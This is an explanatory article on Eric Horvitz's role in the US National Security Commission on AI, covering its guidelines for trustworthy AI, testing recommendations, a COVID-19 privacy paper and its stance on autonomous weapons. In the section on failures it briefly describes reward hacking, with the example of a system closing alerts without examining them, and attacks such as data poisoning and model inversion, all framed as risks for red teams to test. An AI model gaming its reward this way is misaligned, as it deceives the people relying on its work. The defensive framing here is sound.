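# Eric Horvitz on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2019 to 2021

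## The commission and Horvitz's part in it, 2019 to mid-2020

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body of the US government. Congress created it in August 2018, in the annual defense authorization act, to study what the country should do about artificial intelligence for its security and defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist and senior executive at Microsoft, was one of its fifteen members. The commissioners delivered their final report in March 2021, and the commission closed that October. Horvitz's best-known work there was on ethics and trustworthy AI, but he started in a small group on research funding.

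### Mandate and members

Congress gave the commission a long list of subjects, which NSCAI reprinted in its *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Most concern competition: American standing against other countries, research investment, the workforce, and shared data. One item covers ethics, and another covers the risks of military AI, including escalation and international humanitarian law (IHL). IHL, the law of armed conflict, requires armies, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The hardest case for IHL is the autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. NSCAI later devoted a chapter of its final report to the legality of such weapons.

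The commission could only advise Congress and the President, and a recommendation took effect only if an agency adopted it or a legislator wrote it into a bill. The commission had a direct route into legislation through the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, which write the annual defense bills and whose leaders had nominated four of its members. Leaders of six congressional committees nominated twelve commissioners in total, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one. According to NSCAI, Mac Thornberry, the Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services Committee, chose Schmidt, and Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, chose Horvitz. Less than two years later, both men backed a package of provisions drawn from the commission's first set of 2020 recommendations. At a September 2020 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the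 National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the subcommittee chairman James Langevin counted eleven of them in the House defense bill, most to do with the AI workforce.

Smith announced his choice on November 14, 2018. *Thornberry and Smith name new AI commissioners* (Bertuca, 2018) identified Horvitz as a technical fellow and director of Microsoft Research Labs and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of AI. By the time the commission ended, he was Microsoft's first Chief Scientific Officer. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* describes his research as being about using AI amid "the complexities of the open world", meaning outside controlled laboratory conditions. He also had experience with Aether, Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee, whose name stands for AI, effects, and ethics in engineering and research.

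### The research working group

The fullest record of Horvitz's first year on the commission is a batch of his emails from April to September 2019, which the commission had to release after a lawsuit (NSCAI, 2020). The commission had split into four working groups. Horvitz sat in the first, on keeping the American lead in AI research, with Schmidt and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google Cloud. The agenda for the group's first session, on May 8, listed briefings on research trends in the US, China and Europe, a twenty-year research roadmap from the academic community, and where the Defense Department was investing in AI.

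A week before the full commission met in a classified location on May 20, the staff found that they had no security clearance on file for Horvitz. He had given his up more than a year earlier because he had no business need for it. On the day of the meeting he wrote to ask where to join the others for lunch, describing himself as "one of the folks waiting on the security clearance", so he probably missed at least the morning's classified business.

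The group met at the Pentagon on June 28 to discuss federal research funding, with Horvitz due to join by video, and the staff reduced the discussion to six areas for investment. On July 10 Horvitz sent back edits and expansions of all six. On July 11 he proposed a seventh, with sample papers attached, calling the directions in it "intriguing areas for competition". Moore copied the list into a shared spreadsheet with what he called Horvitz's "excellent descriptions". Horvitz argued for the addition by email because the commission was meeting in California on July 11 while he was at a Microsoft advisory board in Cambridge, England. Moore was willing to add it but wanted guidance from Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director. On August 23 Bajraktari said that Horvitz's input was still not in the file because someone had locked the spreadsheet.

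The commission blacked out the names of all seven areas before it released the emails. The seventh seems to have been a field of technical research rather than a proposal about ethics, because the emails mention competition and had papers attached, but this is a guess. The exchange shows that Horvitz shaped the list of research priorities in detail and that his colleagues took his edits seriously, but not whether the seventh area was kept.

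Apart from an entry in a July status report, ethics comes up in the readable parts of the emails only in August, when the staff raised it with Horvitz. They were planning a fact-finding trip to Seattle and asked to talk with Microsoft's researchers about building ethics into research and applications. Horvitz offered a session on AI research and "the responsible fielding of AI technologies", with an overview of Aether. (Fielding means deploying a system and then monitoring and maintaining it, as opposed to designing and testing it.) But the agenda his office sent out for September 12 listed an hour on AI research from Horvitz, forty minutes on Azure (Microsoft's cloud platform), half an hour on best practices in scaling AI, and a final quarter of an hour headed "Federal programs". It did not mention Aether, though Horvitz could easily have covered it under research or best practices.

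### Ethics in the interim report and after

In 2019 ethics was one of three "special projects" that ran alongside the commission's working groups. The interim report that November set out seven consensus principles, two of which concern ethics: that ethical and trustworthy AI is "a strategic and operational necessity", and that any American use of AI must have American values, including the rule of law, at its core. The commission also made more specific judgments: trustworthy AI depends on reliability, robustness, auditability, explainability and fairness; designers should think about ethics from the earliest phase; and systems must preserve individual rights, and respect international humanitarian law and human rights abroad. Another principle made the adoption of AI for defense an urgent priority, and this was the part that drew attention. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the commissioners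 wanted the military to move fast without letting debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development", and to examine "concepts for AI-enabled autonomous operations". They added that they were not glorifying AI-enabled warfare. The commitments to ethics and to rapid adoption are compatible if ethics mostly means building systems that work as intended and that people can rely on, but less so if it might sometimes mean not building a system at all, a case the published principles barely address.

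On the first reading, much depends on testing, usually called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). TEVV checks both that a system meets its specification and that it works for its intended use, since a system can do the first without the second. The commission first made detailed proposals on TEVV in its *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), which also introduced the Key Considerations, its guidelines for responsible AI.

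Sometime between November 2019 and May 22, 2020, the commission raised ethics from a special project to a "line of effort", its name for a stream of work led by a group of commissioners, and listed it sixth and last. It is unclear exactly when Horvitz moved into this work. He appears only in the research group in the emails, which stop in early September 2019, but by May 2020 he was first author of a paper on privacy and ethics. Neither the emails nor the May 2020 notice lists a chair for the ethics group, and the commission blacked out the entry on ethics in its July 2019 status report.

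Two other members of the ethics group are known for certain from the September 2020 hearing. Langevin introduced Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission, as working on both workforce and ethics, and José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, as a member of the ethics group who chaired the workforce one. Both devoted their opening statements to the workforce. Griffiths described eleven working group sessions and interviews with more than 150 experts, and Clyburn argued for a digital service academy and a reserve corps of technologists who would give the government 38 days a year. Schmidt brought up ethics, telling House Armed Services Committee members that the commission had discussed it partly "because we want to win in a way that is compatible with American values."

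### The COVID-19 white paper

The clearest early statement of Horvitz's own views on the subject is NSCAI's *Privacy and Ethics Recommendations for Computing Applications Developed to Mitigate COVID-19*, from May 2020. He wrote it with four staff members and with Clyburn, Griffiths and Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It carries a disclaimer that the views are those of the contributors and not of the full commission.

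Half of it deals with contact tracing by phone. Health workers normally interview an infected person and warn everyone that person has met. An app can do part of this by logging which phones have been near each other. The danger is that whoever holds the logs learns who met whom. In Singapore, users had to register a phone number, so the authorities could identify an infected person. South Korea's apps could reveal someone's age, gender and movements to the minute.

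The four commissioners wanted Congress to deal with this by statute. Every contact tracing app in the country, public or private, would have to follow a set of best practices. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce them and approve a list of acceptable apps. There are twelve practices, and the core of them is as follows:

- Use is strictly voluntary. People learn beforehand how long an app keeps their data and who can see it, and they can withdraw consent at any time.
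- The app collects as little as possible and deletes it automatically, within a window tied to the risk of infection.
- Data stays on the user's own phone. Someone who tests positive may choose to send an encrypted identifier to a server, and other users can then check whether they were close by, without learning who it was.
- What users share is proximity to other phones and not absolute location.
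- Any pooled analysis follows strict rules such as k-anonymity, under which each person's record looks the same as those of at least *k* − 1 others.
- Outside experts, including civil liberties groups, review each design, and developers publish it and invite attacks on it before release.

The remaining practices deal with encryption, people without smartphones, and keeping apps as a supplement to human tracers. The commissioners conceded that nobody yet knew how well any of this would work, because it depended on how many people would opt in.

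The other half is about bias in machine learning tools for the pandemic, such as those that predict which patients will need intensive care. If the training data under-represents a group, a tool may steer scarce treatment away from it. The commissioners asked federal health agencies to break down testing, treatment and deaths by race, gender, census tract and similar factors, and asked Congress to require regular reviews of the results. One warning sign would be a marked difference between races in the share of patients who progress from a positive test to hospital, intensive care, a ventilator and death. Anyone building such tools with federal money would have to document how representative the data was, which definition of fairness they had chosen, and which alternatives they had rejected and why. The commissioners wanted overseers to be able to question that choice because, they wrote,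 "There is no single definition of fairness".

The paper is much firmer than the interim report, whose judgments described what systems should be like. Horvitz and his colleagues now named a regulator and wanted a law to back it. But contact tracing is a civilian matter, and a disclaimer made it easy for the other eleven commissioners to let the paper through, so it is weak evidence that the commission as a whole would have accepted the same approach for national security agencies.

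### Industry members and closed meetings

Four commissioners worked for companies that sell computing services to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Moore was at Google Cloud and Horvitz was at Microsoft. When the final report came out, John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said that industry deserved a voice but that the commission should have had more voices from human rights and civil society, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021).

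Some of the commission's advice looks convenient for vendors. In July 2020 NSCAI urged the Defense Department to give its offices incentives to deploy commercial AI, and to create test beds for commercial products that could serve its missions. The advice may well be sound, and people with no stake in it have probably said the same. In Horvitz's case, the visible links to Microsoft's interests are slight. The COVID-19 paper draws heavily on a contact tracing protocol from the University of Washington and Microsoft, and it recommends Fairlearn, a Microsoft software package for measuring bias, alongside tools from IBM and the University of Chicago. The fifteen minutes on "Federal programs" in the Redmond agenda might be more revealing, but what they covered is unknown.

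Critics focused mostly on Schmidt. EPIC (2021) found that his ethics disclosure form ran to 38 pages, when such forms usually run to a dozen at most, and pointed to his role in Rebellion Defense, a start-up marketing AI to the Pentagon. Newsio, drawing on a CNBC review, reported that he had invested in an AI logistics company five months after his appointment. Newsio also said there was no indication that he had broken any ethics rule, and that the commission was by design a group of industry participants.

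That is close to the commission's own defense. NSCAI described its members as a diverse group of technologists, executives, academics and security professionals who worked by consensus and in a bipartisan way. This answers a charge of partisanship better than one of commercial interest. Schmidt's form shows that there was disclosure. It is less clear whether the commission had a rule on recusal. EPIC's long index of released records lists no such rule, though the two files labeled only "Administrative Records" could contain one.

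For more than a year the public could not watch the commission's meetings, which made conflicts of this kind more worrying. The full commission met privately five times between March 2019 and January 2020, and it received over 100 briefings in its first year. EPIC began asking for records and access in February 2019 and sued in September. Its complaint (EPIC, 2019) relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which obliges agencies to hand over existing records on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which obliges advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers as they go. The timing mattered because, as the court observed in its opinion on Justia, the commission was already preparing its final recommendations.

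Judge Trevor McFadden refused EPIC an emergency order in October 2019, but ruled in December that the commission was an agency under FOIA. The commission then argued that it could not be subject to both FOIA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. McFadden rejected this on June 1, 2020. In a passage that Law & Crime quoted, he wrote that Congress could impose "Janus-like transparency obligations", a reference to the Roman god who looks both backward and forward. The commission had invited public comments a few days before that ruling, but it took a court order to open its meetings.

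The commission held its first live-streamed meeting on July 20, 2020, and Schmidt opened it by praising transparency. Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020) reported that members approved all 35 recommendations without dissent, and it mentioned no recusals. The public saw the commission vote on its framework for ethical AI, but only after the commissioners had worked it out in private.

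## Guidelines for trustworthy AI and the testing recommendations, 2020 to March 2021

By mid-2020 several American agencies had principles for AI but little guidance on how to follow them. The Defense Department had adopted five in February, the intelligence agencies were still working on theirs, and some agencies had none. To fill the gap, the commissioners approved NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that July. They wanted the guidelines adopted at least by the departments of Defense, State, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, by the FBI, and by the intelligence agencies. Agencies were to hold the systems they bought to the same standard as those they built, but could adapt the practices to their own needs.

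Horvitz chaired the line of effort behind the guidelines, according to *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021). He wrote this later version with Jessica Young, Rama Elluru and Chuck Howell. They dated it April 2021 and released it as a preprint that August, with only their four names on it. The full commission approved the July 2020 text and then an abridged update, which NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* lists as part of the March 2021 final report.

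In June 2020, Horvitz appeared on the podcast Eye on A.I. (2020) and discussed the need for training, standards and documentation when agencies use AI for national security. The guidelines later included all three.

### Values as engineering choices

The first of the guidelines' five areas covers values and law. Much of it tells agencies to respect privacy, fairness, human rights and the law of armed conflict, which they mostly had to do anyway. The useful part is about trade-offs. Horvitz and colleagues describe a medical system that estimates the probability that a patient is ill and recommends treatment above some threshold. With a high threshold it misses people who need treatment, and with a low one it recommends costly and possibly dangerous treatment for people who are well. (One sentence in the paper has it that catching more true cases also raises the false negatives. It should read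 false positives.)

In a hypothetical example, an agency screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are threats, and can run its detector at either of two settings.

| Setting | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 990 | 8.8% |
| B | 80 | 20 | 99 | 44.7% |

Moving from B to A catches 15 more threats but raises 891 more false alarms. If these are the only effects that matter, A is better only if a missed threat is more than 59.4 times as bad as a false alarm (891 divided by 15). An engineer who picks A because it catches 95 percent of threats has assumed this, probably without knowing it. The break-even ratio also depends on how common threats are. If only 10 of the 10,000 items were threats and the detector's error rates stayed the same, a missed threat would have to be more than about 600 times as bad for A to be better.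 So an agency that moves a detector to a place with fewer threats should reconsider the threshold, even though the software is the same.

NSCAI asked agencies to document how they make such trade-offs and to review them, but it did not tell them which threshold to choose. At a panel the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists held after the final report came out, Horvitz argued that agencies should be open about what their systems are designed to optimize, work out those objectives with the people who have a stake in them, and then keep testing them for fairness. This account comes from the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research and on whose council he had once sat. Such openness is harder for an intelligence agency than for a hospital, because an adversary may want to know the threshold.

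The interim report had barely considered that ethics might sometimes mean not building a system. The guidelines go a little further. Agencies should set limits based on outcomes they will not allow. If a system looks unlikely to meet its requirements, this "may trigger a review of whether and where it is appropriate to use AI", so the agency has a lot of discretion over whether to hold one.

### Deliberate and accidental failures

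The engineering practices are mostly about how AI systems fail. An adversary can slip bad examples into the training data (data poisoning), work out a model's secret features by sending it chosen queries (model inversion), or tamper with a model during download. Systems can also fail by accident. NSCAI wanted agencies to look for both kinds of failure through red teaming, in which a team looks for a system's weaknesses. To prepare for attacks, the team tries to break the system and make it violate its rules. To find accidental failures, it tests the system under a thorough list of realistic conditions. Few people have the skills for this, so the commission suggested that a whole military service or intelligence agency might share its red teams.

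The guidelines single out three accidental failures that ordinary software testing would easily miss. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward its designers specified by doing something they did not want. For example, a system rewarded for clearing a backlog of alerts might learn to close them without examining them. Another is distributional shift, in which the conditions where a system is used differ from those where it was tested. A model that reads aerial images well at noon, for instance, may do badly at dusk.

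The third is a misspecified objective. A self-driving car has to trade speed against safety, and its designers might score each possible trip as

*U* = *w*₁ × speed + *w*₂ × safety

and have the car choose the trip with the highest *U*. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how much safety the car gives up for speed, and anything the designers leave out has, in effect, a weight of zero. The commission compared the results to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The broom does what he asked, but he forgot to ask for a dry floor.

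Reward hacking and misspecified objectives overlap because in both cases the designers specified the wrong goal. Distributional shift can make a system fail even when its goal is right, and more testing under the old conditions will not reveal this problem.

Some of this comes from Horvitz's earlier research. Horvitz and colleagues cite his 2015 article with Thomas Dietterich on concerns about AI when they mention the Sorcerer's Apprentice. They cite his 1997 work with Adam Seiver on time-critical action for the idea that a formula like the one above embodies values. They took reward hacking and distributional shift from a 2019 catalog of machine learning failures by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others. Most of the list of failures comes from other people, but the insistence on stating objectives and trade-offs openly looks like Horvitz's own contribution.

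### Combined systems, their users and accountability

On system performance, the most demanding practice is to test systems in combination. Horvitz and colleagues give the example of a chain in which one system tracks and classifies objects, another ranks them as targets, and another pairs targets with weapons. The chain can fail even if each system passes its own tests, because each is built on unchecked assumptions about its inputs. Improving one model can also make the chain worse, for instance if the next one had adjusted to its old errors. Testers should concentrate on the connections between systems and the assumptions behind them. Agencies also have to monitor systems in use, because testing beforehand will not catch every problem. Troops may, for example, link their systems with an ally's in ways the developers never expected. Horvitz returned to this subject in Eye on A.I.'s *Eric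 Horvitz on AI and Allies*, where he discussed making American and allied systems work together.

NSCAI also wanted agencies to measure how well human operators and machines perform together, and it wanted systems to show operators a confidence level. This helps only if the confidence is calibrated, so that results reported with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The display should also warn operators when conditions differ a lot from those in training. Many designers rely on human approval of each decision as a failsafe, but Horvitz and colleagues warn that people often get into the habit of confirming a computer's results without scrutiny.

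This part of the guidelines is the closest to Horvitz's own research. The paper cites his work on displaying information for urgent decisions (1995), on when a machine should take the initiative and when it should defer to a person (1999), and on detecting whether someone is too busy to interrupt (2003). His fellow panelist Missy Cummings, who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, said that in her three years flying F-18s, an average of one person a month died because of poor interaction between pilot and machine. According to the Computing Community Consortium, Horvitz said the commission worried about people relying on AI without fully understanding it, which is why the final report calls for training in subjects like statistics and data analysis.

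For accountability, NSCAI asked agencies to name the people responsible for each system and to keep audit trails. If a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war, investigators should be able to re-create what happened. The commission accepted that keeping such records would make systems more expensive. Horvitz and colleagues also point out that an adversary who gains access to the audit tools could learn how the algorithm works and attack it.

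Under the guidelines, people affected by an AI system should be able to appeal, and employees should have somewhere to take their concerns, such as an ombudsman. But the guidelines name no outside enforcer. The commission noted that no external body had the specific job of overseeing AI in national security. It mentioned Congress and the inspectors general but left the question of outside oversight open. In the COVID-19 paper that May, Horvitz and three other commissioners had named a regulator for phone apps.

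### Chapters 7 and 8 of the final report

In March 2021 the commission turned much of this into recommendations for particular agencies. The central idea of chapter 7, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, is that people should rely on a system only as far as the evidence allows, and that they need stronger evidence the more they depend on it. The commission took the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. Justified confidence is more practical to require than perfect safety because an agency can accept less evidence for a program that sorts invoices than for one that helps choose targets. The commission left it to informed human judgment to decide how much evidence is enough.

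The commission concluded that the TEVV agencies had practiced on older systems could not supply this evidence, and that AI would need "an entirely new type of TEVV". Horvitz and colleagues give several reasons. Data shapes a trained model as much as code does, so testers must track versions of both. Retraining takes a lot of time and computing power, which makes it hard to build and test in quick cycles. Performance can degrade over time, so a single round of tests before fielding is not enough. Engineers have little theory to predict where a model will stop working, so they mostly find out by experiment.

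The main recommendations were as follows:

- The Defense Department should set up a TEVV framework with continuous testing, make testing tools easier to get, and change how it writes requirements for new systems. It should also create or update live, virtual and constructive test ranges, which use real people with real equipment, real people in simulators, and fully simulated forces.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should provide standards, performance metrics and tools for judging models, data and training environments, and refresh them regularly.
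- Every department or agency critical to national security, and each branch of the armed services, should appoint a full-time, senior lead for responsible AI. At the time only the Defense Department had a dedicated lead, and elsewhere people mostly did the work part-time as volunteers.
- The National AI Initiative Office should host a standing body of experts in fields such as ethics, law, economics and cognitive science, to advise agencies when they need it.
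- Agencies should have audits, a way of reviewing their most sensitive or high-risk systems, and procedures for appeals and grievances.

The testing recommendations depend a good deal on NIST. The commission observed that agencies had no common metrics for trustworthiness, and continuous testing is of limited use until someone decides what counts as passing.

Chapter 8 covers privacy, civil liberties and civil rights when agencies use AI for national security. Horvitz and colleagues say the guidelines were instrumental in developing both chapters. The practices most relevant to chapter 8 are limits on keeping observational data beyond its original purpose, techniques for analyzing data while it stays encrypted, checks for unwanted bias, and the right to appeal. Their example is a Defense Department model for identifying service members who may become medically unfit to serve. They compare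 it with a commercial health care system that had put Black patients at a substantial disadvantage, which they argue that system's developers could have avoided by considering bias from the start.

### Changes between 2020 and 2021

The July 2020 guidelines came in a short and an extended version, so some of what the 2021 paper adds to the short one may not have been new. The paper keeps the same five areas and much of the wording. In most places, though not in the heading, it changes "American values" to "democratic values", which makes the text easier for allies to reuse. Horvitz and colleagues also present the guidelines as relevant to AI systems in general, not only to national security, and describe the practices as "a floor, rather than a ceiling".

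Other additions are more substantial. Full-time leads for responsible AI now come first among the accountability practices. Where technically feasible, systems whose failure would have grave consequences should be able to recover or fall back on a simpler, more reliable mode. There is also a warning that people may freeze when a machine unexpectedly returns control to them.

The 2021 paper leaves more room for machines to act alone. It keeps the 2020 text's point about finding the right balance between human and machine, but adds that some tasks happen too fast for much human involvement. Its example is the Phalanx, a naval weapon that can react to airborne threats faster than a person could.

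### Outside comments

The first outside comment, *Thoughts on the NSCAI's First Quarter Recommendations* (Wright, 2020), came three weeks before the guidelines. It gave the views of a Computing Community Consortium task force on what the commission had proposed that March. The task force wanted auditing methods that evolve with the technology and reliable ways to establish where training data comes from. The guidelines cover both, though they came too soon afterward to be much of a response.

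The task force also wanted the commission to add trustworthy AI, including fairness, accountability and privacy, to its list of six research areas. (Horvitz had proposed a seventh area in July 2019, but the March list had only six, so the commission had probably dropped it or merged it into another.) The final report partly met the task force's request. Chapter 7 recommends more research on security, robustness and interpretability, a narrower range than the task force had in mind, but Horvitz and colleagues say that the commission worked ethics into the research recommendations of three chapters.

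The most detailed response was the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), which drew on a public workshop. It strongly endorsed the guidelines, mainly because they dealt with practice, whereas more than a hundred other documents offered overlapping principles. Its lead contact, Abhishek Gupta, also worked at Microsoft and sat on a responsible AI board there, so the praise was less independent of Horvitz's employer than it might look.

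Its requests were quite specific, and the final text met several of them:

- The institute wanted agencies to identify the individuals in charge. The full-time leads largely answer this.
- It wanted ways to disengage a system when things go wrong, with backups that do not depend on the AI. The fallback modes in the 2021 paper come close.
- It wanted documentation to be public by default. A footnote in the paper says that agencies should publish it "to the extent feasible", which is weaker.
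- It wanted measurable outcomes for each practice. The paper mostly treats metrics as future work, and the commission passed the job to NIST.

The paper omits the institute's proposals for mandatory budget lines for responsible AI and for a "bug bounty" program to collect reports of failures. Without a budget line, a responsible-AI lead would have to compete for money with the projects the lead is supposed to check.

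The strongest criticism came in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which work on catastrophic risks and AI safety. The three groups feared that political and military incentives would favor speed over safety, and quoted the interim report's line that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction". They wanted TEVV to account for unlikely but catastrophic failures, such as a major escalation or mass casualties, especially where AI systems interact with one another. They also wanted expedited testing to be available only in very unusual cases.

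Ordinary testing is poor at finding such failures. By a standard statistical rule, a system that passes 1,000 independent tests could still fail as often as once in about 330 uses (at 95 percent confidence). Even that estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use. The final text partly addresses the concern by calling for aggressive stress testing, and the 2021 paper recommends special attention to error detection and backup mechanisms where a failure would be especially serious. But the final text does not make catastrophic failures a separate test requirement or restrict expedited testing.

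The groups also endorsed the expert body that the commission had first proposed in March 2020, but wanted it to brief the government twice a year and to publish recordings and transcripts. The commission made the body a standing one, but under chapter 7 it would advise "as needed". Finally, the groups wanted the Government Accountability Office, the Defense Department's inspector general or a similar entity to review the testing process periodically. The 2021 paper acknowledges the benefits of external audits and says that self-assessment may not be enough, but requires no such review.

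## The final report on autonomous weapons, March 2021

In chapter 4 of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission defended the use of autonomous weapons and opposed a global treaty to ban them. It also warned that such weapons could start or widen a war by accident, and its recommendations mostly deal with that danger. The commission set out its position in four judgments.

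### Human authorization

The commission's first judgment was that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, and that some already have, provided a human commander or operator authorizes their use. American weapons have had some autonomous functions for more than eighty years. The commission mainly hoped that AI would improve target recognition. It cited a study of the war in Afghanistan, which found that about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties resulted from misidentified targets. Even flawless target recognition would therefore have prevented only about half of them, and the study does not show that a machine would misidentify fewer targets than people do.

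The commission left it to the commander to judge whether the military advantage of an attack would justify the expected harm to civilians, and wanted weapons that follow the commander's directions on this.

Under this scheme, a human must be accountable for every weapon but does not have to approve every step. Once someone has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can complete later steps alone. The number of steps depends on how uncertain its behavior is, how serious the threat is, and how much time there is to act. The commission compared two equivalent systems operating for about the same time. The one in a city may need fresh authorization often because its surroundings change quickly, while the one underwater may need much less because conditions are predictable and few people are present. Where necessary, designers should build in stops at which a human reviews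 the weapon's status and authorizes its next actions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the underwater weapon can run for ten hours on one authorization, while the one in the city has to stop for a new authorization every ten minutes. Over the same ten hours, the operator in the city makes sixty decisions and may well start confirming whatever the computer proposes, a habit the guidelines warn about. The commission rejected a rule that a human must approve every step because it thought commanders might respond by using unguided weapons, which are less precise and could do more collateral damage.

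Accountability is harder to assign when a weapon does something its commander did not intend. In an endnote, the commissioners wrote that a commander is clearly accountable for a properly tested system that correctly carries out the commander's intent. They also wrote that a human should be accountable for a weapon's development, testing and behavior, but they did not say which human would be accountable after a malfunction.

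### Directive 3000.09 in 2021

The second judgment was that existing Defense Department procedures can ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable autonomous weapons and uses them lawfully. It relied heavily on Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and which the department had amended in 2017. As NSCAI described it in March 2021, the directive had these main requirements:

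- Designers had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Senior officials had to approve any autonomous weapon with lethal capabilities twice, once when development began and again before fielding.
- Testers had to evaluate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon again after any revision to its operating state.

The department also had to review the directive every year. The commission liked the word "appropriate" because it allows more supervision in a city and less underwater, but the same flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken the rule.

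The commission also pointed to the legal review of every American weapon and the lawyers who advise commanders in the field. It wrote that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, had "lauded" the strength and transparency of the American system. But the passage it quoted, from a 2006 guide, only lists the United States among eight countries that review the legality of weapons and have shared the relevant documents with the ICRC. The guide is also six years older than Directive 3000.09, so it is not evidence of how well the department handles autonomous weapons.

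### Rivals and the case against a ban

The third judgment was that there is little evidence that American rivals have equally rigorous procedures. Neither Russia nor China had published anything like the directive. Russia had used poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles in Syria. China was exporting armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, which its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. The commissioners also wrote that both countries "likely" lack equivalent procedures, which is a stronger claim. The Syrian example offers some support for that claim about Russia, but the claim about China is based mostly on secrecy, exports and a manufacturer's advertising.

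The fourth judgment was that the United States should not support a global ban. Governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside other countries' weapons. Russia and China would probably not keep their promises, so a treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. The commission also worried that American forces would find it harder to fight alongside allies who had joined a ban, though no treaty ally had yet supported one.

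Defining autonomous weapons is a problem partly because the definition would determine which weapons a ban covers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), which is skeptical of many objections to autonomous weapons, notes that the Defense Department, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch define them similarly. But their definitions also cover ordinary systems that have existed for decades. A ban based on these definitions could therefore take away weapons the United States already relies on.

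A narrower ban might avoid this, and Horvitz had once supported one. In July 2015 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (2015) calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and over 1,000 AI researchers co-signed* (2015) named him among the leading scientists behind it. In 2021 the commission left open regulating specific types of weapon, but only once an agreement could be verified. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reported that the commissioners approved the final report unanimously. Horvitz could have voted for it and still disliked the weapons described in the letter, but he would have been accepting that a ban on them should wait for verification. The vote covered the whole report, so it is weak evidence of his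 view of this chapter.

### The five recommendations

The commission wanted the United States to take the lead in reducing the risks:

- The government should state publicly, including in its next Nuclear Posture Review, that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. AI could still help with early warning, for example by checking one sensor's detection against others.
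- It should discuss AI in its existing security talks with Russia and start similar talks with China. These might lead to rules of the road for autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The three countries might also agree on "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop their systems from escalating in specified situations without human intervention.
- It should work with allies on standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons, drawing on Directive 3000.09, the Key Considerations and eleven principles from the UN talks.
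- The Defense and Energy departments should look for ways to verify future agreements without exposing secrets. Weapons might, for instance, produce authenticated records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation.
- The same departments should fund research on features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon.

There was a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the 1970s the United States shared permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized arming of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. The commissioners were not sure that any comparable AI technology would make a rival's weapons safer without also making them much better. They also expected makeshift weapons built from commercial parts to be particularly hard to control.

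### Why an unverifiable nuclear pledge might help

Nobody could verify a pledge not to automate nuclear launches either. NSCAI argued that such a pledge could still be stabilizing because it would address "a classic prisoner's dilemma," in which countries have less incentive to automate their launch systems if they are confident that others are not doing so.

Strictly speaking, this is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so confidence in the other side's restraint changes nothing. The commission's description fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint in return. Suppose a country values the four possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

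| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps humans in charge | 4 | 1 |
| Country automates | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival keeps humans in charge, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above 50 percent, so a pledge that raised *p* from 40 to 60 percent would change the country's best choice, even without inspections. But if the 3 were a 5, automation would be better at any *p*, and a pledge would not change the choice.

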